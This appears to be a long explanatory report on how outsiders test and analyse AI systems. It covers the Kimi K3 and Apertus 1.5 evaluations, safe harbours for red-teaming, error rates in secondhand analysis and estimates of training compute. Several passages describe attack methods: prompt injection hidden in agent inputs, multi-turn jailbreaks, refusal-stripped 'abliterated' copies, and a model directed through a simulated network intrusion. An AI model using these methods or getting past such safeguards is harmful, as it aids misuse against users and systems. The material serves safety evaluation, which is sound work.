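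That related model, the Tiny Recursive Model, has a single network of about 7 million parameters and no separate planner. According to ARC Prize, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison fits Schürholt's result, though it isn't an ablation, since the two models differ in other ways. By 2026 some researchers were treating the question as settled. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* analyses how HRM reasons but omits the two modules from its equations, citing ablations that found the split wasn't the main reason for HRM's performance.

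These tests measured HRM's capability, not its safety, and a 27-million-parameter puzzle solver probably poses little danger anyway. But safety arguments often depend on a named component too, and it is easy to make the same mistake with them. A designer might argue that systems like HRM will be easy to supervise because they need a planner that people can watch. The ablation undermines that argument, because a developer could drop the planner and lose very little performance. A critic who thought the danger came from the planner would have the same problem.

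Schürholt put in the transformer before training, so the rest of the system could adapt to it. The ablation therefore doesn't show that a trained HRM ignores its planner. To find out whether a particular trained model relies on its planner, a tester would have to disable or alter the planner in that model and see what changes. This test is the one that matters for monitoring a system already in use.

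A component can also be important for safety without improving a test score. One of LeCun's guardrails might well lower an agent's score by ruling out some effective plans. The right ablation would compare how often the agent deceives or coerces people when the guardrail is present and when it is removed. Similarly, a test of the goal system that Goertzel relies on in Hyperon would have to measure whether the goals survive self-modification, not how well Hyperon reasons.

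### Testing Kimi K3 from outside

Outsiders can also test a large model for danger, whatever its developer has published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The timing was useful because Moonshot could still have changed its plans to release the weights.

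The agencies gave the model initial access to a simulated company network and directed it to attack. The attack was a long sequence of steps that ended with the theft of data. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives these averages:

| Model | Average step reached |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, which the agencies called the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026 | 11 |
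| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 |

The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 wasn't 60% as good as the leading models. Its attempts also varied a lot around the average. It completed the whole attack at least once, so other attempts must have stopped before step 17. For a defender, the best attempt is probably more worrying than the average, since an attacker with the weights can run the model as often as they like. In earlier tests, four closed-weight models had also completed the attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

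According to TechInformed, the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could carry out an attack by itself on a small company's network if the defences were poor. This conclusion is about what the model can do when somebody directs it and gives it access, so it is good evidence about misuse but not about whether the model would attack anything on its own initiative. A company with competent security staff would also be a harder target.

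Developers also test competitors' models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) ran Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through the same safety tests as its own language models. The first part had 88 tasks in English and 16,458 scored answers per model. In the second, each model controlled a software agent in 311 tasks set in isolated browsers, file systems and coding environments. Some tasks were openly malicious requests, some hid hostile instructions in material the agent had to read, and some built up to a harmful request over several rounds. Others were harmless and checked whether the agent was still useful.

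The team that developed K2-Horizon assessed it alongside other developers' models, so it had an interest in the comparison. Running every model through the same procedure makes the comparison fairer. But another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded all the chat answers, and even a 1% error rate would mean about 165 mistakes per model. A small difference between two models could easily come from grading errors.

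Testing only in English is another weakness. In November 2025, CAISI examined an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Safety behaviour could also vary between languages.

How the tester runs the model matters too. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared two set-ups. One used Moonshot's own service, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and the company's filter active. The other used the official weights on somebody else's computers, with reasoning off and no filter. Both are sensible to test because people will use Kimi K3 in both ways. But three things change at once, so the comparison can't show whether the filter, the reasoning or the host caused a difference in behaviour. Running the downloaded weights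 with reasoning on would isolate the effect of reasoning.

Anyone can also retrain an open model and share the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties don't automatically carry over to modified versions, and proposes that developers say whether they repeated their safety tests after each change. A July test of Kimi K3 is therefore only weak evidence about a version that someone else fine-tuned in September.

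### Early access to Apertus 1.5

The developers of Apertus 1.5 helped outside testers assess it. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced the model's release in July, and the technical report followed in October. Before the release, they gave three organisations early access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, Spiez Lab looked at chemical, biological and similar weapons, and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk.

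The developers also made "abliterated" copies, altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and gave the evaluators access to them. Without these copies, a tester might have mistaken a refusal for a lack of dangerous knowledge. Anyone who downloads the weights can also make such a copy. Testing the altered copies is therefore much more relevant to an open model than testing the normal version alone.

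Orange Cyberdefense found that Apertus was of limited use for attacks, much less useful than other common open-weight models, and that it was too poor at producing output in a fixed format to automate them. The developers' own testers judged that, in the cases they examined, the abliterated copies gave no more help with weapons than a web search would. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a more direct method, the human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Such trials need many volunteers and a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

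Apertus's safety training is fairly easy to get round. In a standard test, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but with 31.5% of those that used tricks written by people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against misuse is the model's limited ability. That protection will shrink as they make more capable models. The team tested in five languages and found problems in Serbian, the one with the least training data. For example, Apertus refused less often in Serbian and did not consistently warn about harmful health advice. They judged that none of this should block the release.

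Readers have to take the outside evaluators' findings largely on trust. The technical report summarises Orange Cyberdefense's result in one sentence and gives no separate findings from Spiez Lab. It describes the Cyber-Defence Campus as assessing overall risk in one place and cyberattack abilities in another. Spiez Lab and the Cyber-Defence Campus both belong to the Swiss defence department, and federal universities lead the project, so these two evaluators were closer to the developers than they might have been. The developers reasonably keep their detailed test criteria private because these could help attackers, and they offer their own review on request. They could still have published a short statement by each evaluator.

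Early access more clearly helped with a routine problem. A month before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tried out the models. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, investigated a fault in which the larger model requested information from another program but generated a made-up reply instead of waiting for the real one. The cause was a wrong setting in the files that came with the model, which an analyst could not have found by looking only at the architecture. The developers corrected the setting, and OnPrem.ai confirmed the fix before release.

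### Terms of service and safe harbours

People who test closed models may be violating the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much ordinary safety research, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Companies didn't always enforce these terms, but the paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts used for public-interest research. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also threatened legal action over copyright in its terms.

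Of the seven companies in the study, the team could find an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. In informal conversations, people who had gone ahead with safety research said they avoided the most sensitive subjects or shared results only with friends. As the team acknowledges, this evidence leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it probably understates the problem.

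Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Companies might otherwise sue under US laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or other trusted bodies approve the researchers in advance or by giving them a fair appeal after a suspension. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

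They argued that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. A company's promise also couldn't protect anyone from criminal law. In some places it's illegal to generate certain images even to test whether a model will produce them, and only governments can change that. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

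OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope was unclear. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, introduced a broader standard called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its launch on 20 January. A company that adopts the statement promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own systems, even if the researcher bypasses technical protections, and to lift the relevant restrictions in its terms.

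This covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal but less of the technical half, because the statement doesn't mention suspended accounts or appeals. A researcher could argue that a company can't suspend anyone for breaking a restriction it has lifted, but would have no set procedure for making that argument. The protection also applies only to research that the tester reports to the company. It can't cover a model that one company supplies and another builds into a product unless both have signed up. The AI Agent Index showed that many agents are built that way.

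CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had adopted the framework at its launch, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI chose its own network of testers, some of whom might work only five to ten hours a year. In its policy on security flaws, Anthropic asked researchers to give it notice before publishing details, but supported their right to publish eventually.

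Delaying publication makes sense for a closed model, because the company can fix the flaw first and every user gets the fix. A delay achieves much less with open weights, because the copies people have already downloaded will keep the flaw. In that case it's probably best for the tester to publish how often an attack worked and under what conditions, but withhold the working prompts. Other researchers could ask for the prompts privately.

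### What testing costs

Testing downloaded weights avoids the risk of a ban, and it can be cheap. ARC Prize spent $148.50 to run HRM on ARC-AGI-1, including training, and $201 on ARC-AGI-2. It also published its code, so others can repeat the ablations. OnPrem.ai worked out how to compress the larger Apertus model to run on a single high-end graphics processor, which a university department could afford.

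Ablations that require retraining are much more expensive on large models. ARC Prize could retrain HRM repeatedly because it was small. The main training of the larger Apertus 1.5 model took about 1.5 million processor-hours, even though it only extended an existing model. At $2 an hour, repeating it once with a single component changed would cost $3 million, more than 20 times the size of most grants the Transformative AI Fund expects to make. Apertus's developers have published nearly everything an outsider would need for the experiment, but most analysts couldn't afford to run it at that scale. They would have to use a much smaller model and then argue that the result carries over.

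## How secondhand analysis goes wrong and how errors are caught

Analysts who can't run an experiment have to catch their mistakes in other ways. The table lists seven kinds of error, each with a sign that often indicates it and a way to check for it.

| Error | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the source | A paraphrase with no quotation or page number | Put the original next to the paraphrase and compare words like "most", "all" and "may" |
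| Describing an old version | The newest source is older than the latest release | Look for release notes, revised drafts and recent talks |
| Filling a gap with a design the authors didn't intend | Details that appear in the analysis but in no source | Build a second plausible version and see whether the risk remains |
| Reading "none found" as "none" | "The developer did not test this", with only a search as evidence | Describe the search instead, or ask the developer |
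| Attributing the base model's properties to the whole product | A test result taken from another system's report | Find out which software, settings and filters the testers used |
| Copying another outsider's mistake | Several sources with the same figure and no workings | Trace the figure to whoever published it first |
| Choosing the reading that suits one's prior view | Every ambiguity resolved in the same direction | Argue from the opposite reading |

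### Misreadings and old versions

People often misread a source because they are summarising it in a hurry. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic) to train. On LessWrong, backslashN described this in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) as a statement about Anthropic's most advanced models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied with the wording one of Kaplan's colleagues had used: "Most of the Claude models we released this year".

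backslashN had kept the idea of "most" but applied it to a different group of models. A company could release five small models and one enormous one, and the original statement would still be true. Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have used more than 10²⁶.

Analysts describe old versions because a careful analysis can take months and a product can change in weeks. Someone who applied Byrnes's argument about hunger to AMI Labs today, for example, would be relying on a 2022 list of drives that doesn't appear in LeCun's recent slides. Definitions change too. Epoch AI redefined the confidence field in its database in June 2024, using 90% confidence intervals, according to its *Changelog*. A label copied before then may not fit the current definition.

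### Gaps in the sources

Byrnes knowingly filled a gap in LeCun's paper. He wrote that LeCun's few phrases about social drives were so vague that he could only guess at the design, and he imagined LeCun replying, "No you moron, that's not what I meant". He went ahead anyway with the version in which people rate video frames.

Readers can see from this admission which part of the argument to doubt, but they can easily lose track of a guess in a long post. Byrnes refers at one point to LeCun's plan "as I interpret it", but in the conclusion he predicts what "the paper's proposal" would lead to. A reader who skipped to the end might think LeCun had proposed the video ratings himself.

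Building a second version is the best check available without the designer's help. Byrnes did this briefly when a commenter corrected his guess about the scorer's input. He concluded that his argument about the critic would still hold, which is useful to know even if LeCun never replies.

An entry of "none found" indicates a gap in what the developer has published, and problems often start with the wording. Staufer and colleagues told GPT-5.2, the language model that helped check entries in the AI Agent Index, to write "none found" if "no info exists", but a web search cannot establish that no information exists.

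The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, publishes a collection of test results called Evaluation Cards. It treats an empty field there as "a claim not made", which is a better description. The coalition also says that silence about a safety benchmark is itself information. This is true but easier to misuse, because the silence is information only about what the developer disclosed.

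### Base models, copied figures and prior views

An analyst who can't find tests of a product may use tests of the model inside it instead. The Index told its annotators not to do this unless they explained the context, and its instructions to GPT-5.2 contained a similar warning. Even so, four of the eight safety entries for Claude Code, on the risks evaluated, internal results, outside tests and benchmark scores, rely on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Without that card, Claude Code would have had information in only four fields.

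The card is relevant because it has a section on the misuse of agents. But Claude Code asks for permission before it edits files or runs commands, and users can turn on automatic approval or choose a different Claude model. The product might therefore fail more or less often than the model did in the tests.

Copied mistakes are hard to spot because the copies look like confirmation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, attributed the disclosure about Claude's training to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributed it to Kaplan. A reader who found both might count two sources, but both men work for Anthropic and were describing the same internal figures.

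An analyst's prior views matter most when a source is ambiguous. Byrnes says that much of his post on LeCun is "awfully redundant" with a series he had already written on brain-like AGI. Reusing the argument was reasonable because LeCun's design was inspired by the brain. But an analyst who already has an argument may overlook details that don't fit it. Byrnes missed LeCun's passage about safety guardrails and left out the possibility of learning an objective from human experts, and both omissions made the design look more dangerous.

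Two omissions that both favour the analyst's view are weak evidence of bias, since two coin tosses both come up heads a quarter of the time. If there were eight and all favoured the analyst's view, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 256, and readers should start to suspect bias. The same test works on a designer's optimistic account of their own system.

### Twelve claims at 97%

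Suppose that an argument needs twelve claims, that each is 97% likely to be right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all twelve are right is

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

If an argument depends on twelve claims and an analyst has an independent 97% chance of being right about each, the chance that all twelve are right is about 69%. The chance that the risk is real may be higher, because the conclusion might still be true for other reasons even if a claim is wrong.

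One weak claim can lower the chance that an analysis is right more than many strong claims combined. If eleven claims are each 97% likely to be right and the twelfth is a guess with a 60% chance, the chance that all twelve are right is about 43%, assuming they are independent. The guess lowers that chance about as much as 17 claims at 97% would. It makes sense to spend a day checking the guess before rechecking the other claims.

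Errors are often correlated, because several claims may depend on the same passage or the same assumption. This is what happens to the twelve claims if each one is still 97% likely to be right:

| How the errors are related | Chance that all twelve claims are right |
|---|---|
| No two errors ever occur together | 64% |
| Errors are independent | 69% |
| Four claims share one reading of a passage, the rest are independent | 76% |
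| All twelve claims stand or fall together | 97% |

Correlation between the claims therefore makes a flawless argument more likely. But when something goes wrong, several claims fail at once, and the argument may be impossible to repair.

An analyst may offer two arguments for the same conclusion in the hope that at least one is sound, but the second argument helps less if it shares a claim with the first. If each argument needs four independent claims, each 97% likely to be true, and the arguments share none of them, the chance that both fail is about 1.3%. If they share one claim, that chance rises to 3.7%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same claim could never bring it below 3%, the chance that the shared claim is false.

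Shortening an argument is often the best way to make it more reliable. With four claims instead of twelve, the chance that all are right is 89%. Byrnes's scenario with the beds and heroin drips depends on several claims about what the raters would be asked and how they would score it. His point about the critic requires only that the critic misjudge some plans badly, that the planner search widely enough to find them, and that some of those plans be harmful.

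An analyst can also replace a doubtful claim with a broader one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a module receives video and a 25% chance that it receives internal representations instead. An argument that works in both cases relies on a claim that is 95% likely to be right. Or the analyst can defend a weaker conclusion. It takes fewer claims to show that LeCun hasn't given a strong reason to expect kind machines than to show that his machines would want to kill people.

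None of this works if the analyst leaves a claim out of the text. An unstated assumption can still be wrong, and readers are less likely to notice it.

### What 37 discrepancies measure

The Index's reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of its 1,350 fields, or 2.7%. This figure measures how often the annotators disagreed, not how often they were wrong. Two annotators can agree on a wrong entry because they read the same outdated help page, or disagree about an entry's wording when neither has made a mistake.

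Even if all 37 discrepancies were real mistakes in the original entries, the number left would depend on how many the reviewers noticed:

| Share of mistakes the reviewers noticed | Mistakes at the start | Mistakes left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 | 4 |
| 50% | 74 | 37 |
| 20% | 185 | 148 |

All three rows are consistent with 37 discrepancies. People who review an existing entry also tend to notice less than people who fill one in from scratch, because a plausible answer is already in front of them.

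A team could estimate what share of mistakes its reviewers catch by planting some in the draft. If it planted 20 and the reviewers found 15, they would probably catch about three-quarters of similar mistakes. The team could also estimate how many mistakes remain by having two reviewers work separately. If one finds 30 mistakes and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, the second has found 60% of the first one's mistakes. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the mistakes, the draft contained about 40. Together the two found 36, so about four remain. This estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they trained together or trust the same documents.

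The developers could have caught mistakes that no outside reader would notice, but only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. If each comment concerned a different agent, 26 entries, with 1,170 fields in total, had no substantive correction or confirmation from anyone with inside knowledge. The other companies may have found nothing wrong or may not have read the draft, so their silence shouldn't be counted as agreement.

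Even the entries that drew the four replies may still contain errors. A company is more likely to complain about an entry that makes it look careless than about one that gives it too much credit, so the errors that remain after a right of reply (the designers' chance to correct an analysis) will tend to flatter the company.

### Estimates of Claude's training compute

Outsiders rarely learn whether their estimates were right. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a partial exception. Laboratories usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, but laws and proposed treaties use it as a threshold, so outsiders try to estimate it. Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 post that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

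In March 2025, Willison (2025) passed on a correction from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. After Mollick published a piece about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Even an official cost is consistent with a wide range of compute estimates. At $4 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip, $40 million buys 10 million chip-hours. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the company uses 30% of that capacity, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 an hour, $80 million buys 40 million chip-hours. If a less precise number format doubles the chips' speed and the company uses 50% of their capacity, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of 13. Anthropic's remark about 10²⁶ rules out the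 higher one.

Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models is the clearest example of an outsider revising a figure after the disclosure. He had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. His revision shows how the mistake could have happened. A common approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in its training. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each of them. He now thinks 450 billion and 60 may be closer. The approximation gives:

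- before: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶
- after: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

The model's size enters the calculation twice, because a bigger model is assumed to train on proportionately more text. Overestimating the size by a factor of 1.44 therefore makes the compute estimate 2.1 times too high. Also assuming twice as many tokens per parameter brings the total error to a factor of about 4.2.

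Nesov had inferred the size from what Anthropic's models cost to run and the profit margins the company was likely to make, assuming that its chips ran at 60–70% of their capacity. If they ran at 40%, the same price would pay for a smaller model. He also suspects that Anthropic used a more precise number format than he had thought. He called the original figure a guess, and his revision is a guess too, because he changed several assumptions to fit one new fact and other combinations would fit equally well. He also inferred that the Opus 4 models are among the "most" that used less than 10²⁶.

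Epoch AI used a different method for Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. It inferred 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's benchmark scores, noted that the compute was similar to GPT-4's, and labelled the estimate "Low-precision". Kaplan's statement was about newer models, so it doesn't show that this estimate was wrong. But the method is likely to overestimate compute for a company that gets better at training, because a model that scores well thanks to better algorithms looks like one that used more compute.

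In one example from Kaplan's data, someone who judged a model's size by its capability scores could easily have taken Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a much bigger model than 3.5 or 3.6. According to Radar Digital, the three models had nearly identical results in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities still rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because of later training.

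Anthropic's own account also deserves some caution, because it makes the company look efficient and outsiders can't check it. It is harder to dismiss as self-serving, though, because McCandlish used it to argue for a lower regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he said might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

A high estimate of the compute needed to train a dangerous model can make a safety plan look better than it is, even though it may seem cautious. A proposal called Plan A would let researchers publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN worried that if strong models need less compute than people thought, some clusters that could train them might be too small for anyone to watch. Nesov replied that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He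 guessed that a model like Fable 5.0 would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the latest methods.

### Stating confidence

Epoch AI's confidence labels, which allow for errors of up to 3, 10 or 30 times, would have worked fairly well in the Opus case. If Nesov's revised figure is right, his first one was outside the range for a "Confident" estimate but within the range for a "Likely" one. But the labels allow for errors in either direction, so an analyst can't use them to tell whether a whole group of estimates is too high. An analyst can find this out by recording how each estimate turns out. Without a bias, ten estimates made by independent methods would all turn out too high only about 1 time in 1,000.

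Ranges are more informative than labels, provided that the analyst combines them properly. Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent on computing for GPT-4.5 from three quantities and gave the 10th and 90th percentiles for each:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.19 billion. That would be the right 80% range if the three errors always went in the same direction. If they are independent, all three quantities are very unlikely to be near the bottom of their ranges at once. If each quantity also follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that multiply, the range narrows to about $205–750 million. An analyst who doesn't know whether the errors are related should probably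 give both ranges.

The EvalEval Coalition avoids the problem by leaving a field on its Evaluation Card empty, rather than estimating, when a developer hasn't published a score. This is sensible for test scores but would be less helpful for training compute, because a government that wants to set a threshold needs rough figures and would otherwise make its own guess. A database can serve both purposes by keeping estimates in a separate column from published figures.

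### Replies and correction logs

In Mollick's case, a right of reply let Anthropic give him a fact he couldn't have found in any public source. But Anthropic replied after publication, so anyone who had already read the piece had to come across the correction elsewhere. It is better to ask the designers before publishing, if they are willing to answer.

Few are, judging by the Index. An analyst might do better by asking a company one or two specific questions than by sending it a draft with 45 fields, although nobody seems to have tested this. For a design that exists only on paper, the most useful question would be about the guess the argument depends on most. Byrnes could have asked LeCun in one sentence what input the scorer would receive.

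Staufer and colleagues promised the companies that their correspondence would stay confidential. This probably encouraged some to reply, but it means readers can't tell which entries changed at a company's request. The team could have marked those entries without quoting the emails. A developer's correction is often right, but it comes from an interested party, and readers should know when they are relying on it.

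A public correction log helps with mistakes found later. Epoch AI keeps a dated log that explains changes in both method and presentation. In May 2025, it recorded a new formula for the power a training run draws, so anyone who had copied an older figure knew to recheck it. Corrections to Evaluation Cards are versioned, and anyone can report a wrong number by providing a source.

Both editions of the Index also invite corrections. The first, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), does not turn its entries into scorecards for developers, partly out of concern that its findings could encourage bad risk management. This also limits the effect of errors, because a wrong entry misleads people who look it up but doesn't change the position of every company below it, as it can in a ranking.

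The length of a correction log is hard to interpret. Ten corrections in a year could mean that the work was careless or that many people read it closely, and an empty log may mean only that nobody checked.

### Language models as checkers and co-authors

A language model can compare every sentence of an analysis with its source in minutes, a job no volunteer would want. In the SciCoQA tests, the best model found 46.7% of the known mismatches between papers and code. If a model found the same share of the errors in a twelve-claim argument, and the analyst corrected every error it found, each claim's chance of being wrong would fall from 3% to 1.6%, and the chance that all twelve were right would rise from 69% to 82%.

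That is a large improvement for very little work, but the calculation uses a rate from a different task and assumes that the model is equally good at finding every kind of error. A model that has the source can notice that a paraphrase has turned "most" into "all", but it can't tell from the paper what LeCun would have written if he had gone into more detail.

Staufer and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the existing entry and asked it to look for evidence, which may have biased it toward agreeing with the entry. It would be better to give the model only the question and then compare its answer with the entry. The model also rated its confidence as high, medium or low, but the instructions didn't define these levels, so nobody can show that a "high" rating was wrong. Both problems matter less than the fact that the team checked every source by hand.

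If an AI model writes part of the analysis and then checks it, the model may repeat its own misreading, and the agreement will look like confirmation. A different model is a better checker, but models trained on similar text may share some mistakes, so the human author still has to read the sources.

The author can also measure the error rate by checking randomly chosen statements from the draft against the sources. If a sample of 50 contains no mistakes, the author can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. At 6%, an argument with twelve independent claims would have a 48% chance of being entirely correct. To support the figure of 97% accuracy per claim, the author would need to check about 100 statements and find no mistakes.

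## How outside analyses are received compared with laboratory assessments

A careful outside analysis may still have little influence. Its reception includes whether the designers answer it, whether other researchers cite it, whether developers and governments use it, and whether anyone changes a design or a policy because of it. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company can quietly fix a fault while publicly ignoring the critic who pointed it out, or cite a paper without changing its designs or policies.

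Designers often don't respond to outside analyses. Only 4 of 30 developers gave substantive comments on their entries in the AI Agent Index, though Sutton replied to Byrnes within about a day. Invited reviewers have less trouble getting a response, because the company usually wants to read the draft before publication.

### Citations

The best citation figures compare companies with universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. It splits each paper's citations among its authors, so OpenAI gets half the citations for a paper if two of its four authors worked there.

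| Institutions | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT, Washington, Berkeley and New York University | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |

Universities averaged between 17 and 30 citations per paper, and companies between 32 (Microsoft) and 278 (OpenAI). Universities wrote about twice as many of the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability as companies did, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for theirs than any of the universities. After allowing for a paper's topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that working at one of the companies multiplied the odds of writing a paper in the most-cited 1% by about 4.5.

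Some of this lead has little to do with the quality of the research. Thousands of people build on the companies' models and cite the papers that describe them. A citation also counts the same whether it supports or criticizes the paper. However, the figures leave out a paper by OpenAI staff with about 13,000 citations, so they understate that company's lead.

The study has no data on people like Byrnes because it covered only people who worked at eleven large institutions. It counted research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not posts by independent researchers. Academics at famous universities are at a disadvantage compared with the companies, and someone who publishes on a forum is probably at a larger one, though nobody seems to have measured it.

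### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared first-party and third-party work on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 came from developers who had tested both their own models and other people's.

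On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, first-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. A report scored 1 if it only mentioned a check for bias, 2 if it gave a benchmark result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result.

The comparison is less fair to developers than it looks. The team gave a developer's report a 0 for every subject it left out, but presumably scored a third-party paper about bias only on that subject, since the third-party average could hardly have been so high otherwise. The team found most of the papers by searching for evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones from that search, so it was comparing general reports with specialised papers that had already been vetted. It also scored how much detail a report gave, without judging whether the methods were sound.

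The quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average about 0.56, so the 0.77 average probably includes reports that developers published later.

Comparing a developer's reports with its own earlier ones avoids most of these problems. Meta reported its tests for bias in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. Across the field, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could provide this information.

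The team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit developers in September 2025. One person from a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies prefer to report nothing. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, but the answers are consistent with the decline in reporting.

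Outsiders with access to a model can fully assess it for bias and harmful content, but they can't fill every gap in developers' reports. Only 8% of the developers' release reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties rarely covered them either, because a researcher can't find out who labelled the data by questioning the model. To estimate a model's emissions, an outsider needs to know how much energy it used and where, and one interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even give a data centre's zip code.

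Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations by developers and organisations such as METR because those dealt with other dangers, such as biological weapons. Their results therefore may not apply to catastrophic risks. They found that third parties mostly study popular models from the United States and China. If outsiders choose architectures the same way, an obscure design whose makers have published no assessment will probably get no outside assessment either.

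### Use by developers and governments

Developers rely mainly on their own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves an average of about two others per system card. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

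The mapping shows only the evaluations that developers cite, so it could miss a university team's thorough tests of a model if no system card mentions them. Internal tests also have a practical advantage because a company can run them months before release, when outsiders may not know the model exists.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI defines third-party assessments as those that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about important safety capabilities and protections. These assessments are useful, but they start from the company's claims. An outside analyst who asks why the company never considered some other danger is doing different work, which has no obvious place in a system card.

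Governments increasingly refer to companies' own safety policies. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which companies can sign, also requires one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%.

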